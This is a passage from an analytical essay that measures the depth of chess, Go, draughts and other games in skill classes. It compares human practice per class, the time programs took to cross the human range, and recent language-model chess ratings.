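The number of classes predicts only part of the computation needed to learn a game. Each step up in board size multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven, so 9×9 took about 118,000 times as much as 3×3. The 8.5 extra classes account for a factor of about 1,500. The remaining factor of nearly 80 arises because programs on larger boards need more training before they improve on random play. Two games with the same number of classes could also differ in how much of this early training they require.

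Jones also noticed that a program with twice its opponent's computation won about two thirds of the games. The same result follows from a toy contest in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins. The Elo model holds exactly there, and rating gaps add up. A player with ten times as many draws has odds of 10 to 1, which is a rating gap of 400 points, not far from the 500 in Hex.

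Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, repeated the experiment with Connect Four and Pentago, a game of five in a row on a board with rotating quarters. Ratings again rose with the logarithm of computation, according to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024). Within each game, moving up one class therefore requires multiplying the computation by a constant factor, which could differ between games.

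### Search and human learning

These experiments keep the players the same, which no comparison of human ratings can do. They are most useful for comparing versions of one game, because the same program is likely to have similar strengths and weaknesses on each board. Comparisons between different games are much less reliable. For example, Cauwet and colleagues found a far wider range for Y than for NoGo, but their Y ladder starts at one simulation and their NoGo ladder at 125.

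A beginner also probably doesn't play like an expert with less time to search. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) models people new to a game as running a few quick simulations that look only a short way ahead and are guided by rules of thumb, whereas Monte Carlo tree search became successful largely because it can play very well without such rules. More search is still part of getting better, since *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* found that more skilled players plan further ahead. But people also learn to recognise patterns and ignore bad moves, so they can improve without searching more.

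Lantz and colleagues regard this kind of knowledge as a compressed form of search, and they think games that reward only search have few skill levels for people. A jump like the one between 500 and 550 simulations in Killall-Go may mean only that the program has begun to find one line of play, which a person might learn in an afternoon. Browne similarly says that his results show there is room for strategies to exist but don't identify them. He wanted his test programs to play slightly better than an average person, because a superhuman program that plays differently could give a misleading picture of the game.

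Training probably resembles human learning more than extra search does, since a trained network carries what it has learned from one game to the next. Jones found that the two can replace each other in Hex. On the 9×9 board, a program with ten times as much training needed about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well. A series of programs with increasing training can therefore cover the same ratings as a series with increasing search, even though only the first involves learning. Neither series shows how many hours a person would need to move up one class.

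## How much learning one class represents

The upper classes of a game take people far longer to climb than the lower ones. In chess, a class near the bottom takes perhaps 100 or 200 hours of casual play, while a class near master level may take more than 10,000 hours of practice. The amount of learning in a class therefore varies within a game, even though a class represents the same winning probability at every level, and it may also differ between Go and chess.

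### The dispute on Life in 19x19

Members of the Go forum Life in 19x19 argued about this in August 2013, after some said that Go has a slightly wider range of ratings than chess. One member, Boidhre, asked how much the extra range mattered if gaining a level took much more effort in one game than in the other. HermanHiddema, a Dutch 4 dan, replied by inventing "3-go", a best-of-three match of Go. Like deca-chess, it has a wider range than the single game but is no harder to learn.

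palapiku went further and denied that winning percentages have anything to do with depth, since players pass so quickly through the lowest ranks. Counting classes instead of rating points, as Ravera did, answers only part of this objection. Nearly everyone who keeps playing gets through the three or so classes from 30 to 20 kyu, and very few people ever climb the seven from 1 kyu to 9 dan.

Two members, hyperpape and jts, defended the count. They pointed out that chess also has an easy stretch, from about 300 to 1,000 points, so it is fair to count the beginners' levels in both games. jts guessed that the first 1,000 points take a week or two, and was more impressed by the last 1,000, which build on everything below them. hyperpape argued that the count measures something real because players at each level know more, or play better, than those one level down. But hyperpape thought that Go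 and chess are about equally hard to master, and that a contest in multiplying huge numbers in one's head might have more levels than either game but be less interesting.

jts also tried a direct count at a 65% threshold and got 26 levels for chess and 40 to 48 for Go. The ratio of 1.5 to 1.9 is in line with other estimates, although the Go figure relies on the European rating formula from before the 2021 revision.

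palapiku answered with a model in which a player's strength is something like the number of hours they have studied, and the chance of winning depends on the ratio between two players' strengths. In the simplest version, a player with three times the opponent's hours wins 75% of the games, so each class triples the total. Someone who starts with one hour of study and climbs 12 classes would then need 531,441 hours, or about 60 years without sleep. Tripling is clearly too steep, but a smaller multiplier gives a curve of the same shape, in which every class costs more than the one before.

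jts had no quarrel with the rising cost, but didn't think it had much to do with depth. Climbing gets harder with altitude, and nobody measures a mountain by how tired the climbers are. palapiku replied that the best players are still far from perfect play, so what limits them is the human mind, and by that reasoning Go, chess and most other board games are equally deep for humans. Another member, Splatted, turned the mountain around: comparing games by their rating ranges is like comparing mountains by how high hikers get before they give up.

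Much of this is a disagreement about what "depth" means. But the model also raises the empirical question of how quickly the learning required for each new class increases.

### Practice per class in chess and Go

For weak players, the best figures come from chess websites. In *What Can 100,000 Chess Players Tell Us About Improvement?*, Ashman, Park and El Dibani followed about 100,000 Lichess accounts for a year in games with around ten minutes a side. Players who started between 700 and 750 gained 123 points on average, or one class about every year and a half. The standard deviation was 187 points, so many gained nothing.

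The database held about 18 million games, or 180 per account. It recorded only the winner of each game, so the true number per account may be closer to 360. At 20 minutes a game, that is 60 to 120 hours of play a year. If the weak players played as much as the others, they needed between 90 and 190 hours to climb one class, not counting study away from the board. The true figure may be slightly higher, because some players with low ratings have only had a bad run and recover without learning anything. Chess.com reports a similar pace in *Celebrating A Year Of Chess Improvement*, where the average member of its 2025 improvement challenge gained 116 points at the same kind of game.

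The figures for strong players come from a questionnaire that 104 members of Buenos Aires chess clubs filled in. Campitelli and Gobet, in *The Role of Practice in Chess*, asked them how many hours a week they had practised at each age, then looked up their old international ratings. The players' national ratings ranged from 1490 to 2473. Between their third and twentieth years of serious practice, the 17 players with master titles gained an average of 7 points a year, and the 35 with an international rating but no title gained 1. At those rates, gaining one class would take the masters 27 years and the others 185.

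Individual players probably improved faster than this. Each year's average covers everyone who had an international rating at the time, so players who joined later with lower ratings reduced the later averages. *Playing off the curve*, a study of how chess players' ratings change with practice, describes another group of international players whose average rose from about 2200 to over 2500, a gain of more than a class and a half.

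*The Cognitive Psychology of Chess*, a Chess.com article about the Buenos Aires survey, reports that players took an average of 11,000 hours to reach 2200. Counting from 600, that is about 1,300 hours for each of 8.4 classes. The International Masters, whose title normally requires a rating of 2400, reported 27,929 hours. Going from 2200 to 2400, about one class, may therefore have taken as much as 17,000 hours. The true figure is probably lower, because their total includes practice after they reached 2400.

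| Part of the chess scale | Source | Practice per class |
|---|---|---|
| From about 700 | Ashman and colleagues | 1.6 years, or 90–190 hours of games |
| 600 to 2200 | *The Cognitive Psychology of Chess* | 1,300 hours on average |
| 2200 to 2400 | *The Cognitive Psychology of Chess* | Up to 17,000 hours |
| Masters, third to twentieth year | Campitelli and Gobet | 27 years |

Lichess ratings and international ratings are on different scales, so the table shows only orders of magnitude, but that is enough to test the model. If the hours tripled with each class and reached 11,000 at 2200, a player rated 700 would have had just two hours of practice. If they doubled, that player would have had 47 hours and would need another 47 for the next class, which is much closer to the Lichess figures. The programs that Jones trained to play Hex needed 2.4 times as much training for each class, so people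 and programs may not differ much in this respect.

Individual players vary widely around these averages. One player reached 2200 after about 3,000 hours, and another needed more than 23,000. An earlier paper on the same survey, *The role of domain-specific practice, handedness, and starting age in chess* (Gobet and Campitelli, 2007), also reported that the slowest player to become a master needed eight times as much practice as the fastest.

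The number of hours it takes to climb a class also depends on how people practice. *Not All Practice Is Created Equal* tracked 44,213 players on Chess.com, who spent more than 90% of their time playing games. An hour of deliberate practice (activities designed to improve play) was associated with 3.61 times as much improvement as an hour of games. At that rate, a class that takes 150 hours of games would take about 42 hours of deliberate practice. But people who choose to study may also be more motivated to improve, which could explain some of the difference.

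In Buenos Aires, however, ratings were more closely related to hours spent with other players, including tournament games (a correlation of 0.54), than to hours spent studying alone (0.42). By contrast, Burgoyne (2019) found that in a larger sample of 377 players, tournament play added nothing to the prediction once study and instruction were taken into account. The surveys covered different countries and defined group practice differently, so neither shows conclusively how much players learn from a tournament game.

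There is less evidence for Go. *Exploring the brains of Baduk (Go) experts* studied 17 young Koreans who had trained for an average of 12.5 years by the age of 17. If they were about as strong as a new professional, or 7 dan on the European scale, they had climbed 12.4 classes from 30 kyu, or almost exactly one a year. Without their training hours and their ranks along the way, we can't tell whether a class takes more work in Go than in chess.

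If hyperpape is right that the two games are about equally hard to master, a class in Go represents less learning than a class in chess. Suppose the champion in each game has put in 3,000 times as many hours as a beginner, and each class multiplies the hours by the same factor. Each class would then double the hours in chess, which has 11.6 classes from an adult beginner to Carlsen, but multiply them by only 1.6 in Go, which has 16.8. Go would have about 45% more classes than chess without taking any longer to master.

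### Effort as the unit

*Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth*, the LessWrong post that introduced deca-chess, proposes replacing the class with the gap between how well a player does half-heartedly and at full effort. Everyone would enter a tournament with matches long enough to rule out luck. In some matches the organisers would tell a player to take it easy, and in others to try as hard as possible. The game's depth would be the number of these gaps, measured at each level of skill, that fit between the worst player and the best.

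The new unit removes the effect of match length. Suppose that a typical chess player is 200 points weaker when playing half-heartedly. The 2,200 points from beginner to champion then contain 11 units. In deca-chess, a ten-game match makes every gap about two and a half times as wide, including the gap between half-hearted and full effort, so the count is still 11. Coin-chess also has the same count as chess, because long matches average out the coin tosses. The unit is also meaningful to players, who could be told that the gap between them and the champion is five times the gap between a lazy game and a serious one.

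The comments raise objections that are harder to answer. One commenter wrote the measure as a fraction, the gap between the best player at full effort and the worst player slacking, divided by the gap between a typical player at full effort and the same player slacking. This fraction is largest when effort makes little difference, so a height contest still counts as extremely deep, as does a contest over who has spent the most on Pokémon cards. Another commenter noted that players who go all out may tire and do worse at the end of a long tournament, so telling them to try harder could give misleading results.

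In reply, the post's author suggested also measuring how people improve over time with and without effort, which would bring the unit closer to learning. The unit currently measures how much concentration improves a player's results on the day, and that could be the same in two games even if one takes ten times as long to learn. Another suggestion was to plot rating against the amount of computation a program uses and see how soon extra computation stops raising the rating, but a program's computation may not match human effort.

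### The range among trained people

The distance from beginner to champion reflects both how much training improves a person and how much trained people differ. If everyone trained extensively, the range in Go would be much narrower than the full scale. One commenter in an online discussion about AI guessed that the median person could reach a few amateur dan with that training, which would leave only about ten stones between an unusually bad player and the best.

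The ten stones between 1 kyu and 10 dan cover a quarter of the 39 ranks from 30 kyu to 10 dan, but more than half of the classes. By the European formula, they contain 9.3 classes, while the ranks from 30 kyu to 1 kyu contain 7.5. If "a few amateur dan" means 3 dan, the median person gains 9.1 classes by training and ends up 7.7 classes below the champion.

In a survey of 377 chess players, Burgoyne found that study, instruction and tournament play together explained 36.3% of the variation in ratings. Predictions based on these three factors were typically off by 221 points, which is more than a whole class. If everyone in the sample had trained equally, the standard deviation of their ratings would have fallen only from about 275 points to 221.

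The Buenos Aires survey gives a similar result. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* calculates from the correlation of 0.42 that practice explained 18% of the variation. The correlation of 0.54 for group practice gives 29%. The ratings of players with equal practice would still have a standard deviation of 186 to 200 points.

If trained players' ratings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 221, a champion who is the best of about 235,000 players would be 4.6 standard deviations, or 1,017 points, above the average. An unusually weak trained player would be two standard deviations, or 442 points, below it.

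| Distance to the champion, in classes | Go | Chess |
|---|---|---|
| From a beginner | 16.8 | 11.6 |
| From an unusually weak trained person | 9.3 | 7.6 |
| From a typical trained person | 7.7 | 5.3 |

On these estimates, training takes a typical person a little over halfway up the scale in both games. The close agreement is partly luck, since the Go column depends on one person's guess. If the median person could reach only 1 dan, they would be 8.8 classes short of the champion instead of 7.7. In the chess column, equally trained players look more different than they are because people misremember their hours and some have better teachers. But the samples include only people who took up competitive chess, so they probably leave out many who would have done badly at it, which makes the differences look smaller.

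Some psychologists think that practice explains most of the remaining differences too. In *Building a Human Master*, a thesis on training strong Go players, Antti considers long deliberate practice the most important factor in expertise and the idea that expertise depends on inborn qualities outdated. Gobet and Ereku (2014), in *Checkmate to deliberate practice*, use Carlsen's career as evidence against this view. *Answering research questions without calculating the mean* reports that several players in the Buenos Aires survey had put in more than 20,000 hours without becoming masters, which is also hard to reconcile with it.

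However, differences between equally trained people needn't be inborn. After three years of serious practice, the future masters in Buenos Aires were already about half a class ahead of the other rated players, although both groups had practised about the same number of hours. The masters had started serious practice at 10 to 12, and the others at around 14. Campitelli and Gobet conclude that practice is worth more at a younger age, so an adult who practised as many hours as a master might still never catch up.

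## How long machines took to cross the classes in each game

Chess programs took about half a century to progress from beginner strength to surpassing the world champion. Draughts (checkers) programs took about 38 years, and Go programs took between 30 and 49. Published counts of the classes in these games differ by much more than these times do, so a game's depth is a poor guide to how long programs took to cross its classes.

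The dates come from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how fast AI has progressed. In 2020 it published short histories of several games, each with an estimate of the traversal duration, the number of years between the first program at beginner strength and the first one stronger than every human. The sources listed in the histories include Wikipedia, private conversations and graphs with no cited data.

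### The dates for each game

For chess, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives a crossing time of 49 years, from 1957 to 2006. The starting date comes from an unsourced graph in Hans Moravec's book *Robot* (1999), which shows a machine rated about 800 in 1957. The machine was probably running the Bernstein program, the first that could play a complete game. Another unsourced graph, by L. Stephen Coles, shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950, before any program could play a complete game. AI Impacts chose Moravec's date because he seemed more reliable and because it preferred to err towards a narrow human range.

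AI Impacts ends the crossing in 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, against Garry Kasparov's 2851. Programs and people earned these ratings on separate lists, so this date could also be wrong by several years. Many people would end the crossing in 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then the world champion, which would make it 40 years. AI Impacts doesn't use that date because winning one match doesn't prove that Deep Blue deserved a higher rating than Kasparov.

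Chess programs didn't slow down after passing the champion. They gained a class about every four and a half years between 800 and 2902 points. After that, they gained one about every four years until July 2020, when the best program on the Swedish list had 3558 points. On a different list, Stockfish had 3652 points in April 2026, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026).

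For draughts, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) puts the crossing time at 38 years, from 1956 to 1994, but describes the data as unreliable. Christopher Strachey's program first ran in 1951, but nobody seems to know how well it played. Arthur Samuel of IBM showed a better one on television in February 1956. AI Impacts infers its strength partly from a story that IBM's share price rose 15 points when shareholders saw the program. Jonathan Schaeffer, who later led the team behind the draughts program Chinook, wrote that Samuel's program soon beat novices easily.

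By 1962 the program was clearly past beginner strength, since it beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as a former champion of Connecticut, though he didn't win that title until four years later. If the program only reached beginner strength in 1961, the latest date AI Impacts considers, machines took 33 years to cross the classes.

The checkers program Chinook became world champion in 1994 without beating the best human player, Marion Tinsley. They drew six games before Tinsley withdrew because he had pancreatic cancer. The draws show only that Chinook was about as good as Tinsley, so 1994 may be too early a date for the end of the crossing. The latest possible date is 2007, when Schaeffer's team worked out how to play without ever losing. Tinsley was far better than any other human, so the crossing would have ended earlier if measured against the second-best player.

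The date when machines reached beginner level is least certain for Go. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that the crossing took more than 30 years, from some time before 1987 to 2017. Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968, but its strength is unknown. Early programs had no ratings because they didn't play in human tournaments, so the evidence that they had passed human beginners by 1987 is limited to informed guesses, some by David Fotland, who wrote a leading Go program. If Zobrist's program already played like a beginner, the crossing took 49 years, as long as in chess.

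The end is much clearer. AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one in March 2016 (Dean 2026, *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*). In May 2017 it won every game of a match against Ke Jie, then ranked first. Grace considers one short match weak evidence, but points out that a new version that October won 89 of 100 games against the one that had played Ke. If the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke, the October version should win more than half. This assumes that rating gaps add up, which they often don't, but the May version's clean sweep leaves plenty of room for error.

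*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) estimates that the crossing took about 21 years, from 1998 to 2018. The period starts with the game's release because Korzekwa's impression, from private discussions with people who write StarCraft programs, is that a program without access to hidden information could beat a new player from the beginning. It ends in December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. Komincz had finished about 13th in that year's professional standings.

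AlphaStar therefore hadn't shown that it was stronger than every human, even though Korzekwa's table labels the range "beginner to superhuman". It also played StarCraft II, a sequel to the 1998 game. Its strength relative to people depends partly on how fast the rules let it give commands.

### Years per class

Dividing each duration by a published count gives the average time per class. The ranges for Go correspond to durations of 30 and 49 years. StarCraft isn't in the table because no published list of depths includes it.

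| Game | Years | Classes | Source of the count | Years per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 49 | 11 | Mérő, from Regan's memory | 4.5 |
| Chess | 49 | 14 | Robertie | 3.5 |
| Draughts | 38 | 10 | Mérő, from Regan's memory | 3.8 |
| Draughts | 38 | 8 | Robertie | 4.8 |
| Go | 30–49 | 40 | Robertie | 0.8–1.2 |
| Go | 30–49 | 25 | Mérő, from Regan's memory | 1.2–2.0 |
| Go | 30–49 | 16.8 | European rating formula | 1.8–2.9 |
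| Go | 30–49 | 13 | Mérő, Hungarian edition | 2.3–3.8 |

The estimate of 3.5 years per class for chess is too low, because Robertie's 14 classes start at a rating of zero and the first program in AI Impacts' history was already rated about 800. The range from 800 to 2902 contains 11 classes, so 4.5 years per class fits the dates well.

At 4.5 years per class, machines would have taken 178 years to cross Go's classes with Robertie's count, 111 with the count Regan remembers, 75 with the European formula and 58 with the lowest count. All four are longer than the history of computer Go up to AlphaGo. A guess of 40 years for every game, regardless of depth, would have been wrong by no more than 10 years. The longest actual duration is at most 1.6 times the shortest, while Robertie counts five times as many classes in Go as in draughts.

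The data do not rule out a constant pace. With 11 classes for chess, 8 for draughts and 13 for Go, and a 1968 start for Go, machines took 4.5, 4.8 and 3.8 years per class, respectively. These rates are similar, but the class counts come from three different lists, and 1968 is the earliest possible start date for Go. With 40 classes for Go and a 1987 start, machines took a sixth as long per class in Go as in chess.

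The counts from official ratings are better founded. They give 11.6 classes in chess, from an adult beginner to Magnus Carlsen, and 16.8 in Go. By those counts, chess programs took 4.2 years per class and Go programs took 1.8 to 2.9. Go programs therefore climbed 1.4 to 2.4 times as fast, and the range comes entirely from uncertainty about when Go programs started.

### Shared computers and convenient start dates

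Three games are a very small sample for a test, and their histories aren't independent. Programmers were working on chess, draughts and Go at the same time from 1968 to 1994, so faster computers became available for all three at once. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* says processor power doubled every two years. At that rate, counting doublings instead of years wouldn't change the comparison between games.

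The start dates also depend on when computers and the games themselves became available. Chess and draughts programs began in the 1950s, when programmers first had usable computers, and StarCraft programs began in 1998, when the game was released. No crossing that ended by 2017 could therefore have lasted much longer than 65 years, whatever the game's depth. The table also includes only games in which programs had finished crossing the classes, so the durations may look more alike than they would in a complete list.

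The amount of work differed too. According to computer-go.info, a few amateurs wrote the early Go programs, and it was only from about 1990 that growing numbers of people worked on them full time. Large companies later put considerable resources into Go. Programs at an event in November 2014 ran on laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips in October 2015. If a company had spent that much on Go in 1995, programs might have crossed the classes faster, though the methods AlphaGo used didn't exist yet.

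### How Go programs climbed

The average time per class also hides large differences within a single game. The website computer-go.info lists well-publicised games of Go on the full-size board between leading programs and people of known rank. It adjusts the person's rank for the handicap, so a win by the program gives a lower limit on its rank and a loss gives an upper limit.

At the end of 1997, three Taiwanese trainee professionals, each about 6 dan, gave the Go program Handtalk an 11-stone head start, which lowered their effective level to about 6 kyu. Handtalk, the leading program of the time, won two of the three games. That puts it at roughly 6 kyu, though three games are too few to determine its rank precisely.

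From about 2000 to 2006, faster processors hardly helped Go programs. Chess programs could use the extra speed to look further ahead, but the same kind of search didn't work well in Go. That changed in 2006 with UCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search that could use many processors at once. By 2011 the program Zen played at about 5 dan on an internet server. In late 2014 programmers began to add neural networks, and less than three years later a program beat Ke Jie.

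The table below converts these ranks into classes with the European rating formula, placing the best human at 10 dan.

| Period | Rank of the best programs | Ranks gained | Classes gained | Years per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1987 to 1997 | 30 kyu to 6 kyu | 24 | 5.4 | 1.9 or more |
| 1997 to 2011 | 6 kyu to 5 dan | 10 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| 2011 to 2017 | 5 dan to 10 dan | 5 | 6.3 | 1.0 |

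Go programs gained 0.7 ranks a year from 1997 to 2011 and 0.8 a year afterwards, if one stone means the same at every strength, as computer-go.info assumes. Measured in classes, their pace nearly tripled after 2011, because the top ranks contain more classes than the ones below. If most of the progress between 1997 and 2011 came after UCT, programs also climbed at about a class a year from 2006 to 2011.

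AlphaGo itself rose even faster. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, a 2 dan professional. Computer-go.info's conversion places him at 6⅔ dan on the amateur scale. Five months later it beat Lee Sedol, who counts as 9 dan. If AlphaGo was only just stronger than each opponent when it played him, it gained 2.9 classes in five months. But it won all five games against Fan Hui, so it may already have been much stronger in October and gained less.

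Go programs crossed these last classes without a wholly new method. Dean, who covers AlphaGo in a Cornell University course, describes it as a combination of fairly standard pieces. Several ingredients had to be combined before programs could cross the remaining classes, and the number of classes left in 2011 couldn't be used to predict when that would happen.

### Language models make the crossing again

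Since the early 2020s, language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have also been moving up the same classes in chess. They can play by writing down their moves, without help from a chess engine (a program built to calculate moves). Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* compares their play to human play because the models use pattern recognition to narrow down the moves they consider.

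The longest series of ratings is on the website chessbenchllm. Each model receives the position and the moves so far and must answer with a move. If the move is illegal, the model gets one more try, and a second illegal move loses the game. The site sets its rating scale using engines with known Lichess ratings, including some that imitate people of a particular level. A program that picks legal moves at random has a fixed rating of 400, the lowest that Lichess allows.

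The table shows selected models from chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, each at its highest-rated setting. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for each rating.

| Model | Released | Rating | Games | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | November 2022 | −500 | 299 | −588 to −412 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 6 | 204 | −82 to 95 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 118 | 1545 to 1741 |
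| o1 | December 2024 | 148 | 83 | 33 to 262 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1334 | 27 | 1079 to 1589 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 1963 | 51 | 1813 to 2112 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 2178 | 18 | 1973 to 2384 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 1996 | 61 | 1895 to 2096 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 1867 | 11 | 1637 to 2098 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 2243 | 13 | 2038 to 2449 |

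GPT-4 and o1 rank below the random player mainly because the random player never makes an illegal move. Language models other than GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct entered the human range between o1 and o3, in the winter of 2024–25 or soon after. From o3 to Gemini 4 Carbon, they gained 909 points, or 4.8 classes, in 19 months, which is about one class every four months. Because there were so few games, the true gain could be anywhere from 3.0 to 6.5 classes.

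chessbenchllm estimates that Gemini 4 Carbon's rating corresponds to about 2132 on the international scale. This is about eight classes above Mérő's adult beginner and 3.7 below Carlsen. If language models covered those eight classes after December 2024, they took less than two years, or about three months per class. Dedicated chess programs averaged four and a half years per class, nearly 20 times as long.

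GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct doesn't fit this history. In 2023 it was already as strong as many club players, and it stayed ahead of most newer models until 2025. Another estimate from that year, cited in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025), put GPT-3.5 Turbo's rating at about 1750. The Instruct model continues a text instead of holding a conversation, and it probably played well by continuing game records like those in its training data. If we count from its release, language models have gained only 3.1 classes in a little over three years, or about one class a year, which is still more than four times as fast as the dedicated programs.

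The number of classes can't explain the difference in speed between language models and early chess programs, since both played the same game. Language models learned from a huge amount of writing about chess, and they run on computers that companies bought for other purposes. Early chess programmers had neither. The number of years machines take to cross a class therefore varies even within chess, before any comparison with Go.

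Progress has also been uneven. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from June 2025, is rated 345. Gemini 3 Pro, which came five months later, is rated 1963, or 8.5 classes higher, but only when it reasons at length before each move. At its medium setting it is rated 623, seven classes lower. Among OpenAI's models, o3 was rated 1334, GPT-5.5 was rated only 523 at its best setting a year later, in April 2026, and GPT-6 Astra reached 1996 that September.

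At the top, Gemini 4 Carbon is only 65 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, well within the margin of error. The cost improved more, falling from $3.95 a game to about $0.35.

### How far up are they?

Other tests can give very different levels for the same model. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, had each model play 32 games against eight engines and also reported ratings on a Lichess scale. Their rating of 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro is close to chessbenchllm's. But they rated GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071, while chessbenchllm rated it at 1587 with the same high reasoning setting, a difference of about two and a half classes.

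Leaderboards with their own scales disagree even more. *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1415 on Google's Game Arena, and a later issue lists it at 1869 elsewhere. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin et al., 2025) estimated o3's rating, at a low reasoning setting, as 758 on the Chess.com scale, where the average user has 611. Chessdom reported that the organisers of Game Arena gave o3 an estimated human rating of 1686 in August 2025, nearly five classes higher.

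The lists disagree partly because they use different scales and partly because they have different rules on illegal moves. A model that sometimes loses track of the pieces does much better if it can retry an illegal move. The change over time on one list is more trustworthy than any single level. chessbenchllm's author predicts that language models would score lower against people, who are better than engines at finding and exploiting a weakness.

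Even the favourable estimates place general-purpose models well below the best humans. Bhaskar and colleagues put the median grandmaster's Lichess rating at 2730, which is 2.8 classes above their figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their own model, QUEEN, reached 2697, but it contains a chess engine's neural network, so it isn't a language model playing unaided.

In Go, the best comparison uses test positions instead of games. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) tested models on the KataGo-Bench-1K benchmark, along with networks that imitate human players of different ranks. The benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.92 with ratings from a tournament among several of the models. In the results listed in Wizwand's *Playing Go on KataGo-Bench 1K*, the network that imitates an 18 kyu player scored 67.4% and the 9 dan version scored 87.8%. The best general-purpose language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored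 34.3%, while LoGos, a language model with special training in Go, scored 88.6%.

These percentages can't be converted into classes, but they show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet plays far below an 18 kyu, and possibly below any human beginner. That model dates from February 2025 and was no better at chess, where it scored −80 on chessbenchllm. Claude Fable 5.2, from the same company, reached 1867 in chess 21 months later, so the Go scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

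## Forecasts made from class counts and how they fared

In December 2014, Ken Regan calculated that if Go programs improved as slowly as chess programs had, they would need another 99 years to match the best humans. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than 15 months later. Regan had warned his readers not to rely on that figure. The calculation is still useful because each step can be checked against what happened.

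### Regan's 99 years

Regan starts from the chess scale in *The New Chess World Champion*. With a beginner at 600 and classes of 200 points, a player who is d classes above a beginner has a rating of

600 + 200d

Chess's 11 classes put its human champion at a rating of 2800, and shogi's 14 put its champion at 3400. The best chess program of the day, Komodo 8, was rated about 3300, or 13.5 classes above a beginner. If shogi programs had also been 13.5 classes above a beginner, they would have been just below the human champion. Humans were in fact barely holding out against shogi programs, and Regan thought the estimate felt about right.

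He then estimated the pace. If computers double in speed every two years and each doubling adds 50 points, the 18 years or so since Deep Blue beat Kasparov should have added 450 points. That also fitted, since Komodo was almost 450 points above any human. Go, at 25 classes, was 11 classes deeper than shogi, so he wrote

(25 − 14) × 9 = 99 years

Regan doesn't explain the figure of 9 years per class. At 450 points in 18 years, each class would take 8 years, for a total of 88. Perhaps he rounded 450 points to two classes and divided 18 by 2. He also says the estimated gain per doubling had dropped from 50 points to about 30, and at that rate Go would have lasted 147 years.

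Regan warned that much of the progress in chess came from better algorithms, sometimes in jumps. One of his readers pointed out that such a jump might already be under way in Go, where a neural network trained on professional games had just beaten the program GnuGo 97% of the time without looking ahead. Regan added a note about it two days after publishing the post.

Much of the error comes from the count of 25 classes for Go, which he gave from memory. With the 16.8 classes from the European rating formula, the same calculation gives 25 years. With the 13 to 15 in Mérő's Hungarian text, it gives anything from nine years earlier to nine years later, a range that includes the right date but is too wide to be very useful.

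The chess scale is also too short for the comparison. Go's 25 classes correspond to a chess rating of 5600, but the limit of 3700 that Regan derives from draws is only 15.5 classes above a beginner. If he is right, chess programs can never climb 25 classes, so we can't use their pace to estimate how long that would take.

### Yamashita's extrapolation

People who looked at the Go programs themselves came much closer. Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, graded his own predictions about AI and found that he did best in areas he knew well and where he could extend a numerical trend. An earlier post of his, written between AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, cites the example of Hiroshi Yamashita, who in 2011 extended the trend in the strength of Go programs and predicted that they would overtake humans in four years. Yamashita knew the field well, having written the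 Go program Aya and the shogi program YSS (Chessprogramming wiki, *Hiroshi Yamashita*).

Brundage calls the forecast one year off. It was two years off if the crossing ended with the match against Ke Jie in 2017.

The original source is probably an article by the Go writer Peter Shotwell. Brundage links to a file named "Supercomputer Go" on the American Go Association's website, and the association's *The Bob High Memorial Library* lists Shotwell's *A Time Line of Supercomputer Go*. *Shotwell Updates Computer Coverage, Challenges Kissinger* (Laird, 2011) announced a thorough update of that article in October 2011, which fits the date of the forecast. Brundage doesn't reproduce Yamashita's data or calculations.

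A simple calculation gives about the same answer. The professional player O Meien wrote in *見通せない向こう側になにかがありそう* (2013) that programs had gained roughly one stone a year since they adopted Monte Carlo methods. Zen was 4 or 5 dan in 2011, so at one rank a year it would have reached 9 dan, the level of a top professional, in 2015 or 2016.

A forecast that counted in classes could still have been good. By the European formula, 6.3 classes separated Zen, at 5 dan, from the best human. Go programs would have closed that gap in 2028 at their average pace since 1997, 2.7 years per class, or in 2017 at their faster pace after 2006, about one year per class. Regan erred by using the pace of chess programs and by measuring the distance from shogi's depth instead of from the level that Go programs had reached.

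Yamashita was also lucky. In the same column, O Meien noted that programs had come no closer to the top players over the past year, and he wasn't sure that their current approach would ever get them there. Before AlphaGo, top professionals could still beat the best programs after giving them three stones, according to a history by the University of Alberta. An event notice from the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, JSAI (2015), put Go programs at only 5 or 6 dan amateur that April. Brundage acknowledges that anyone extending the trend at that point would have predicted a later date than Yamashita did.

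Expert judgement varied even more than the calculations:

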